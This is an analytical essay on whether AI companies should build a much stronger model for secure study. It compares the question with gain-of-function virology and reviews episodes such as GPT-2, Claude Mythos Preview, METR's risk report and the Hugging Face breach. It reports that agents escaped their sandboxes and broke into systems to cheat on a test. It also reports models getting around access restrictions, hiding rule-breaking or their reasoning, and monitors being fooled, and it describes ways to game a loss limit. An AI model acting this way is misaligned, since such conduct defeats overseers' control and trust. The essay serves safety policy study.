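The expected benefit was early warning, because researchers who know which mutations help a virus spread can look for them in wild birds. The virologist Troy Sutton says the important mutations in both experiments were in the same surface protein, and that new H5N1 viruses with such mutations now get priority for vaccine development. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch doubts that viruses in the wild will follow the same path as those in the laboratory, and says the work provided no new information for developing countermeasures against H5N1 in humans.

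According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a government advisory board first wanted to withhold the exact mutations, then supported publication with revisions. In 2014 a series of accidents in federal laboratories changed the politics. Workers were exposed to anthrax, one laboratory sent out samples contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten smallpox samples in a refrigerator. The accidents showed that even highly respected laboratories make mistakes, though none involved engineered viruses. That autumn the government paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS.

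The pause ended in 2017 with a new review process, which does not appear to have rejected any proposal outright. A project that gave some of its funding to the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside both the pause and the new rules. Nobody has established whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, but after the pandemic the dispute was no longer confined to experts.

A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it and to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which followed in July 2026, says that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any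 circumstance".

In AI too, researchers make the thing they fear, the public bears the risk without having agreed to it, and others can use the results as a recipe. The scientists least worried about an experiment are the most likely to run it, so they shouldn't be the only judges of its safety. Lipsitch and two colleagues proposed borrowing a rule from the ethics of experiments on people, under which the research must produce benefits "unprocurable by other methods". By that rule, a company shouldn't run a secure test to answer questions it could answer with weaker models.

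The comparison fails in one way that favours the secure test. Kawaoka's or Fouchier's virus might never have arisen in nature, whereas AI companies are already trying to build much stronger models, so the danger the researchers want to study is probably coming anyway. Lipsitch's doubt about wild viruses also has less force, because a company can test the same model it might later use, although the model may behave differently outside the laboratory.

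Other differences make the AI experiment more dangerous. A virus can't plan an escape or help design its successor, and nobody stands to make billions by using it. The US government could also stop much of the virus research by withholding grants, but it would have to forbid the AI work because AI companies spend their own money.

### Would waiting make the jump bigger?

One argument for building strong models early is that waiting creates a compute overhang, meaning existing computing power that isn't yet used for the strongest possible AI. Suppose the computing power available for one training run doubles every year. Companies that train a new model each year would use twice as much each time. If they all stopped for five years while factories kept making chips, the next model could use 32 times as much as the last.

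Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used this argument in his February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that if AGI came sooner, less unused computing power would have built up and the takeoff would probably be slower. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to investors about raising as much as $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Critics pointed out that a bigger supply of chips would add to the overhang he had warned about. His post had also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast training compute grew.

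Altman's defenders reply that unused chips don't pile up if companies use them right away. That answers the worry that a stockpile would allow a sudden jump in the size of training runs. But once AI can do AI research, companies could switch chips from serving customers to running AI researchers, so a larger supply could still make a takeoff more abrupt.

The overhang argument gives only weak support to a secure test. The test would not use up much spare capacity, because companies have little of it. If the test led to a halt, it would also create an overhang, because a finished model and a proven method would sit unused, and capability would jump as soon as somebody decided to use them. Altman's post recommended learning from the use of weaker systems, which is different from secretly building one far ahead of the rest.

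### Building for defence

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them for defence. He expects other people's AI agents to attack computer systems, pursue aims of their own and perhaps help to create engineered pathogens. Aligned models could secure infrastructure, stop hostile agents as they act and invent new defences. He believes people have only a short time to use the best available models to protect critical systems.

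In the same essay, he warns that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness" and calls it absurd to race ahead whatever the consequences. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and says OpenAI will withhold further scaling when necessary.

Defence is a good reason to use a strong model that people can trust, but a weaker reason to build one before knowing whether they can trust it. If the test shows that the model is misaligned, the company can't safely put it in charge of protecting power stations. Defenders also have to fix the weaknesses a model finds, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators of critical infrastructure sometimes leave known flaws open for years or even decades. A better model might therefore help attackers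 sooner than it helped defenders.

The argument is strongest when hostile AI of similar ability is about to appear. A company several years ahead of everyone else would mainly be defending the world against dangers its own model had introduced. In the meantime, it could use weaker models to fix known flaws, which would probably do more good than finding thousands of new ones that nobody had time to fix.

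### If others will build it anyway

OpenAI and Anthropic were closely matched in April 2026, so if a cautious company declined to build something, someone else would plausibly build it soon. A competitor can also take on a customer that a company refuses. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models in a dispute over safety limits, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks hours later.

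But it doesn't follow that racing is always best. In an example from Carlsmith, a country estimates a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Suppose the country values survival at 100 if it ends up in charge, 60 if its rival does, and 80 if they share power. Going slowly together then has an expected value of 72, compared with 50 for building first and 24 for letting the rival build first.

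The country does better by racing if its rival is racing, and by holding back if its rival is holding back. Each side's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and assuming that everyone else will race can lead them to do so. Carlsmith adds that cooperation isn't guaranteed, because someone who doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless.

The claim that others will build it anyway counts both for and against the secure test. If a competitor would train an equally strong model six months later, the test adds less danger, because much of that danger would have come anyway. But a warning from the test also does less good unless the competitor acts on it. A company can't claim that the warning would protect everyone if it also assumes that competitors would ignore it.

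### A worked trade-off

As an invented example, suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20% without a secure test. A warning that people heed lowers it by 10 percentage points, but the test itself adds 7 points through accidents and faster AI development.

If there is a 50% chance that people will heed the warning, the expected benefit is 5 points, but the risk still rises to 22%, so the test does net harm. If the chance is 80%, the expected benefit is 8 points and the risk falls to 19%. At 70%, the test leaves the risk unchanged.

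If 3 of the 7 added points come from using the test model for AI research, a company that kept the model out of research would add only 4.

| Chance that people heed the warning | Risk if the test adds 7 points | Risk if the test adds 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 21% |
| 50% | 22% | 19% |
| 70% | 20% | 17% |
| 80% | 19% | 16% |

Banning research use lowers the break-even point from 70% to 40%. In this example, that strengthens the case for the test more than raising the chance that its result is heeded from 50% to 70%.

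So far, the example assumes that the test always produces a warning when one is needed. If it does so only 70% of the time, and people heed 80% of the warnings, the warnings lower the expected risk by 5.6 points. If the test itself adds 7 points, the overall risk rises to 21.4%. It would be higher still if a clean result led a company to deploy a dangerous model sooner.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a much stricter standard. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Seven percentage points is more than 20,000 times as much. However, the atmosphere faced no such risk without the atomic test. When the risk is already 20%, a strict limit on the danger a test adds could rule out a test that would lower the total risk.

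The real figures are unknown, and they aren't independent. Commercial pressure makes a company more likely to use the model early and less likely to heed a warning, so it both raises the risk of the test and reduces its benefit. When Lipsitch presented risk calculations at a 2015 workshop, Fouchier replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." But anyone who decides to run the test is also making a judgement about these quantities, and writing them down at least lets other people challenge them.

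### When the objection wins

The objection holds if the company has not committed to stop. The company needs to name in advance the results that would make it stop, and someone outside the company needs the power to enforce that commitment. Without outside enforcement, it is hard to believe that the company has a 70% or 80% chance of heeding a warning, especially when a competitor is about to release a similar model. A review would not raise that chance much if it never rejected anything, as seems to have happened in virology.

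The objection also holds if the company plans to use the model for its own research during the test, or can't protect the weights for as long as the study will take. Security has to be in place before training starts, since each checkpoint is already worth stealing. Mills reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow more work on security, so such a delay is possible even in a competitive market.

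Even a well-protected test is a bad idea if weaker models could answer the same questions, or if no competitor is likely to reach the same level for years.

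## What happened when companies studied or held back stronger models

No company has announced a secure test as a planned experiment, but several have studied a model much stronger than the public ones or held it back for a while. Their actions give some evidence of whether a company would heed a warning, contain the model and keep it out of its own research.

### GPT-2 in 2019

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, describes the earliest case. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which was much larger and more capable than GPT-1, but withheld the full model and its code because it feared misuse. A few news outlets got limited access to a demonstration. OpenAI later released a partial version, and the full model months after that.

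GPT-2 was weak by later standards. It could write several coherent paragraphs, but longer texts often drifted into nonsense. Many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

In a 2025 post that described AI progress as continuous, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an earlier belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, said that none of the caution depended on that belief. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and many security experts had thanked the company. He worried that the new account would make people demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before a company held anything back. The staged release fits Brundage's account, though others at OpenAI may have had different reasons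 for it.

Delaying a model can be right even if the model turns out to be harmless. If a company delays ten models and only one of them would have done serious harm, nine of the delays will look foolish afterwards, yet the policy may have been worth it. But people may take the next warning less seriously. The GPT-2 case offers little evidence about containment, because OpenAI feared what other people would do with the model, and nobody expected it to break out.

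### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company then, for the first time, kept a model from general use by its own staff for 24 hours while a small group checked whether the model might damage internal systems. The model passed, and an early version went into widespread internal use on 24 February.

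On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, largely because of the model's hacking skills. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

Mythos Preview was a large step for a single model. On Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, it scored roughly 161, against roughly 153 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At the previous pace, an 8-point gain would have taken about six months. In Cotra's example, that gain is about a fourfold increase in effective compute, much smaller than the 16-fold or 256-fold increase a company might aim for in a secure test.

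Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which model it treated as the start of the new trend. The highest figure starts from Opus 4.6, so it depends on a single two-month gap between two models. Opus 4.7 followed soon afterwards and was back on the old trend, so Mythos Preview initially looked like an outlier.

METR's measurements could not show how big the step was. METR estimated that an early version had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The low end is below the roughly 12 hours it had estimated for Opus 4.6. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This problem would be much worse in a secure test, because the model would be further beyond researchers' existing tests.

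Anthropic gave outside access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. It gave access to the launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June, when Anthropic decided to add about 150 more organisations. So the partners used the model for a lot of useful defensive work while it was unavailable to the public, but the number of organisations with access was about to quadruple within two months.

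### What the first review missed

The 24-hour review did not reveal how risky the early versions were. Staff later observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In the worst of them, early versions got around restrictions on their access, and in rare cases they tried to hide that they had broken a rule. Anthropic found no clear cases of such concealment in the final version. It believes the models were trying to finish their assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden aim.

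Anthropic admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it began using these versions. Its automated tests could not easily reproduce long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents happened. Some of the behaviour was also too rare for a one-day review to catch. Clear cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in a million programming sessions, and a behaviour that rare has at most about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 trials.

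Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a wide margin, but thought the model probably also posed the greatest alignment risk of any the company had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to much more dangerous places. Staff gave Mythos Preview more freedom and checked on it less often because it was so reliable. A secure test that measured only how often a model misbehaves would miss this effect, since the danger also depends on how much people trust the model.

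In response to what it learned, Anthropic changed the training several times, added tests for reckless behaviour and urged its partners not to use the model where mistakes would be hard to reverse. But it kept using the model internally throughout. Anthropic later offered Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and, according to *Behold Mythos!*, sold Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. Holding back the first model therefore delayed public access to this level of capability by months.

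### METR's look inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered models that companies were already using internally. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information such as how staff used them. It did not publish a measure of how much more capable these models were than the public ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the project.

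METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a serious effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

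METR had a fairly mundane motive in mind. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The agents could complete some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but they were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

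A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors for severe misbehaviour. Playing a misaligned AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Today's models have to write out their reasoning on hard problems, so METR thought these models would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

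This reassurance may not last, given the warning from Pachocki that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide.

METR showed that outsiders can study unreleased models at four competing companies. It thinks repeated assessments of a whole company are much more promising than a single check before each public release. The summary does not mention any changes the companies made because of the findings.

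### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. Agents running the models got out of their isolated test environments and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. That model was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the incident did not require a model far beyond OpenAI's main models.

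Warning signs had appeared weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May a team at OpenAI noticed an agent communicating and using the internet in ways it was not supposed to. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team fixed the faults it knew about and testing resumed, but the people in charge of the response did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. The attack began within days.

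Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July prompted an investigation, which linked OpenAI's agents to the attack a day later. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

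This fits METR's conclusions from two months earlier quite well. The agents pursued an attack for days without OpenAI's knowledge, though this was not exactly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started them. They could not stay hidden once OpenAI actively investigated.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the break-in gained them no points. This should worry anyone planning a secure test, since such a test would also give a very capable model problems nobody knows how to solve.

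The models were also more dangerous in testing than in the product, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. When it later added the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during these tests fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI monitored the models' written reasoning in most of its internal programming work, but not in these tests.

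OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible but slightly generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident, and they might do worse on a different kind of attack.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page study therefore did not examine why the earlier warnings had not stopped the tests, which is probably the most important question in deciding whether to trust a company with a secure test.

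In response, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Research continued. The record number of experiments per researcher that Fortune reported came only about a month after the attack. A company can pause its largest training run while using existing models more than ever.

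### The report on unreleased models

The Axios report of 24 November 2026 covers the strongest models but gives the least detail. More than two dozen sources told Mills that recent models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some sources thought researchers could solve this, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. The sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading versions of it.

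An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither spokesperson, as quoted, denied that the unreleased models are much stronger or that they are hard to control. The lack of a denial is weak confirmation at best, because companies rarely discuss unreleased products in detail.

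Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but all of them are anonymous. The article doesn't say how many work at each company, how many saw the tests themselves, or how many were describing the same event. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a journalist than contented ones. So the "many employees" said to think the models are too unsafe to release could be most researchers or a small minority.

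The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that at least one unreleased model has extraordinary abilities, and the Hugging Face attack shows that an unreleased model can escape a badly monitored test. Neither event shows that the newest models would defeat good containment. To establish that, outsiders would need test results, a description of the safeguards in place at the time, and the number of failed attempts.

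### Scoring the episodes

The table scores each episode against the case for a secure test and the objection to it.

| Episode | Did early study reveal danger? | Did containment hold? | Did internal use speed up research? | Did anyone stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Very little | Yes, but the model could not have tested it | No sign of it | Full release delayed by months |
| Mythos Preview | Yes, though the first review missed much of it | Partly | Probably, by less than a factor of two | Public release only |
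| METR's risk report | Yes | METR studied monitoring, and a person could fool it | Agents did significant engineering work | No stop reported |
| Hugging Face | Yes, by accident | No | Unclear for this model | Some training, after the attack |
| Axios report | Yes, according to anonymous sources | Reportedly not | Unknown | Under debate |

These episodes support the claim that companies can learn about a model's dangers before releasing it. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have gained its hacking skills at the same time as defenders. Anthropic could not have learned exactly how good the model would be at hacking by studying weaker ones, so this knowledge passes the test that Lipsitch and his colleagues proposed for virology.

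These cases give much less support to the claim that some kinds of misbehaviour appear only above a certain capability. Reckless shortcuts, cheating and occasional concealment turned up in many models at several companies. Anthropic says that even the early versions of Mythos Preview were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, but could do more damage when they went wrong. That is closer to what we would expect from gradual growth, with familiar faults becoming more serious as models improve. None of these models was far enough ahead to rule out a threshold at some higher level of capability.

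Containment was weakest where testers deliberately removed safeguards, and it failed with models that were not far ahead of the public ones. Better monitoring would probably have prevented the worst of the Hugging Face attack. Still, the case for a secure test assumes that a company can contain a much stronger model, and the record so far gives little reason for confidence that it can.

No company kept its strongest model purely for study, but Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard that it was too dangerous to release. In a survey, technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled the speed of overall progress, because research also needs computing power. In a separate survey of 18 people, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level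 researcher.

Anthropic attributed the model's gains to human research, but it was less confident than it had been for earlier models that AI was not dramatically accelerating progress. By October METR estimated that the company's pace had roughly doubled. Nobody can say how much of that increase came from Mythos Preview, but using the model to speed up the company's work is the kind of internal use the objection warns about.

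These five cases are a poor sample for estimating how often companies heed warnings. Outsiders hear about a model when the company announces it, when it causes an incident, or when it worries employees enough that they talk. The table would not include a company that quietly studied a dangerous model and deleted it, or one that ignored a warning without any visible consequences.

Even so, the companies have been much quicker to delay a public release than to restrict their own use of a model. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 and Anthropic delayed Mythos Preview because of a test result or a forecast. In these episodes, the only model a company is known to have withheld from its own researchers is the one behind the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI did that after the attack.

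## The alternative of small steps and agreed limits

The alternative to a secure test is never to build far beyond what people already understand. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the 2025 post in which the company reinterpreted its caution over GPT-2, gives the reasoning. If AGI came in a single leap, people could only practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. If AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, people can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Under its version of this policy, which it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a series of slightly stronger models and learns from the use of each, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

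Real use can reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. If a product handles a million tasks a day, a one-in-a-million fault will occur about once a day, although someone still has to notice it. Releasing each model also gives schools, employers and governments time to adapt, which laboratory work cannot do.

### What iterative deployment assumes

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, though its author doesn't speak for the whole institute. It points out that "continuous" normally means only that progress follows the trend people would have extrapolated. Being able to predict an upheaval doesn't make it manageable. The response also argues that OpenAI predicts centuries of change in a few years while calling the process gradual. That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI wrote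 that the transformation would start within a few years and didn't say when it would end.

MIRI's more important argument is that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, companies should wait until they know how to build it safely. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help to align superintelligence, but admits that this is unproven. MIRI replies that nobody knows whether AI will be able to solve alignment before it can cause a catastrophe. If it can cause a catastrophe first, small steps will only delay the disaster slightly.

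Waiting is only useful if people can learn something in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says he thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then could hardly deceive or act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who expects a hard takeoff could answer that today's models are still like bacteria compared with a superintelligence.

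Iterative deployment becomes less effective if the largest advances happen in internal use, even if growth is smooth. Suppose a company trains a better model every two months, uses each one for research and sells every third. Its staff see small steps, but everyone else sees one big step every six months. Two models that outsiders never saw help build each new product. The company still learns from its own use, though mostly about programming and research. People who defend hospitals or power stations learn nothing until the release.

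OpenAI did the most to popularise small steps, but its post allows for exceptions. If a model's risks become unacceptable, the company expects to test it in secure, controlled settings. It might then limit the model to trusted users, or release things the AI has made instead of the AI itself.

### A threshold for dramatic acceleration

Companies also decide in advance which levels of ability, known as capability thresholds, call for further precautions. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It matters more to the hard-takeoff debate than most thresholds because it directly concerns the feedback loop.

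Anthropic's October 2024 policy defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one year, measured at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. The company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years of progress would be a gain of roughly 1,000-fold.

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled doesn't settle whether the company has crossed its threshold. Cotra thinks it has, but Anthropic told investors only that it might do so imminently. The answer depends partly on the baseline, and METR used the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. In Cotra's example, a year at double speed brings a 256-fold gain in effective compute, which is only about 1.6 years of progress at the 2024 pace.

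The words "due to AI" are also open to dispute. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. METR would not be surprised if the true overall factor were as low as 1.3, which few people would call dramatic.

A threshold that people can dispute for months is a poor trigger for urgent action. METR's study took eleven weeks. In that time, a company moving at twice its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in about five months. Nobody can measure a change of pace until it has lasted a while, so the trigger has to be well below the level people fear. Anthropic's early warning threshold, which its models may already have crossed, is more useful in this respect.

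### The pacing proposals

A company's own thresholds don't bind its competitors. In the autumn of 2026, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI began proposing limits for the whole industry, under the name "pacing the frontier".

In his September essay, Amodei says companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents no more misaligned than the ones in that attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. His plan begins with outside evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of that coordination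 is legally difficult, so he thinks it will need government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

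Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, welcomes Amodei's essay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but thinks it asks for too little. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and resume only if negotiations failed and China was determined to race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small.

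Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A limit on how fast every company may improve would keep the leader in front, while a limit on the capability any company may reach would let the others catch up.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to exceed a set level of capability, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He hopes that a first limit would lead to a series of them. Altman supported the idea, though Davidmanheim (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that OpenAI staff soon stressed that it was not yet a specific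 proposal.

OpenAI has some evidence linking a model's pretraining loss to how well its reasoning can be monitored. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower pretraining loss reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Both changes probably make written reasoning a less reliable guide to how a model thinks, although the researchers describe their measures as imperfect.

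Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's post in December but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises them:

- Loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning.
- A company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, without making the model weaker.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

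The findings of Pachocki and colleagues strengthen the last objection, because a limit meant to protect monitoring could push companies towards a kind of training that also undermines it.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to oaoage, Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. These measures are closer to what people fear than loss is, but they are much harder to take. Even METR's long study at Anthropic left a wide range of plausible answers, and a model that can evade monitoring may be able to hide that ability. Loss is easy to measure precisely but misses so much that a limit would probably need the other measures too.

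### What a limit on step size would catch

Suppose companies agreed that no new model could have a loss more than 0.02 below that of the best model researchers had finished studying. A step of that size took about eleven months at OpenAI's pace before 2026, but takes less than seven weeks at the pace since February. A limit on the size of steps does little by itself, because companies can take small steps quickly. It has to come with a minimum period of study or a milestone that researchers must reach before the next step.

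The limit would cover any improvement in pretraining, whether it came from more chips, better text or better algorithms. This is an advantage over limits on training compute, which would have treated Magic's and DeepSeek's equally good models very differently because Magic used much less compute.

Among OpenAI's past models, the rule would have stopped GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, but allowed o3, whose loss was only 0.002 lower. Yet o3 was the more capable of the two and is the advance that looks most like a jump. Its lead over GPT-4o on Anthropic's index was equal to about a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace.

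The limit also wouldn't cover gains in the efficiency of running a model. If engineers cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of ten, its loss stays the same, but the same chips can do the work of ten times as many AI researchers. In the growth model described earlier, that makes progress about three times as fast if λ is 0.5 and experiments aren't the bottleneck. A company could therefore run much of the feedback loop without changing the model's loss.

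Comparing different companies' models is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss per token. If two models have the same total surprisal of 100 on a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses are 1 and 0.77. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. The companies would also need a common test text that none of them could train on.

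Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. If one token in 200 contained a Z, and the model's surprisal at each was 20 higher than it should be, the average loss would rise by 0.1. By comparison, OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. An auditor who looked at individual tokens would spot this trick, but others would be subtler. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, unless a company sets out to sabotage its own score.

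Companies could also keep improving their methods while they waited at a limit, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. In Cotra's example, better algorithms alone raise effective compute fourfold a year. After a two-year wait, a company would have a 16-fold gain ready to use, or 256-fold if its chip supply had grown at the usual rate. If the limit then disappeared, capability could jump by as much as in an ambitious secure test, but without the security. Pachocki's series of limits would reduce this danger if companies still had to stop and study at each one.

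### Limits on research

A limit on research would also slow the development of new methods. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check these disclosures, and then use less of their computing power to make AI more capable. In one of their examples, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's computing power. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They expect this to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

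Cutting the share from 64% to 15% leaves this research with less than a quarter of the chips it had. Software that doubled in efficiency every eight months would make up for the loss in about 17 months, though efficiency should improve more slowly under the cap. A fixed cap on inputs therefore delays the loop but may not stop it.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than let companies relabel the work that matters. Their definition is sensible and still allows safety research and serving customers. But the same experiment can often make a model both more reliable and more useful, so companies and auditors would argue constantly about how to classify such work.

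Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on compute to limits on what models can do. His second choice is a deployment lag. The full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* discusses such lags for recursive self-improvement, which would make a company wait before using a new model in its own AI research. Of these measures, a lag deals most directly with internal use, because researchers would have time to study each model before it helped to build the next. Enforcing a lag would require an auditor who could see what the company's chips were doing. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that the US government start with a temporary pause on improving the strongest models, including internal ones, which the group believes the government could order with little preparation.

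### Small steps or one large test

Suppose developers want to learn about models with 256 times today's effective compute. They could get there in four steps, increasing compute fourfold each time and using and studying each model for six months before going further. This would take two years, which is the normal pace in Cotra's example. At twice that pace, a company could train the most capable model within a year and study it in a secure setting.

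| | Small steps with agreed limits | One large secure test |
|---|---|---|
| Information gained | Rare faults, misuse and social effects, in models slightly ahead of today's | Abilities and faults of a model far ahead, but only in a laboratory |
| Time lost | About a year here, compared with the doubled pace | Little before training, but the finished model may sit unused for years |
| Coordination | Every leading company has to join | One company can do it, though others have to heed the result |
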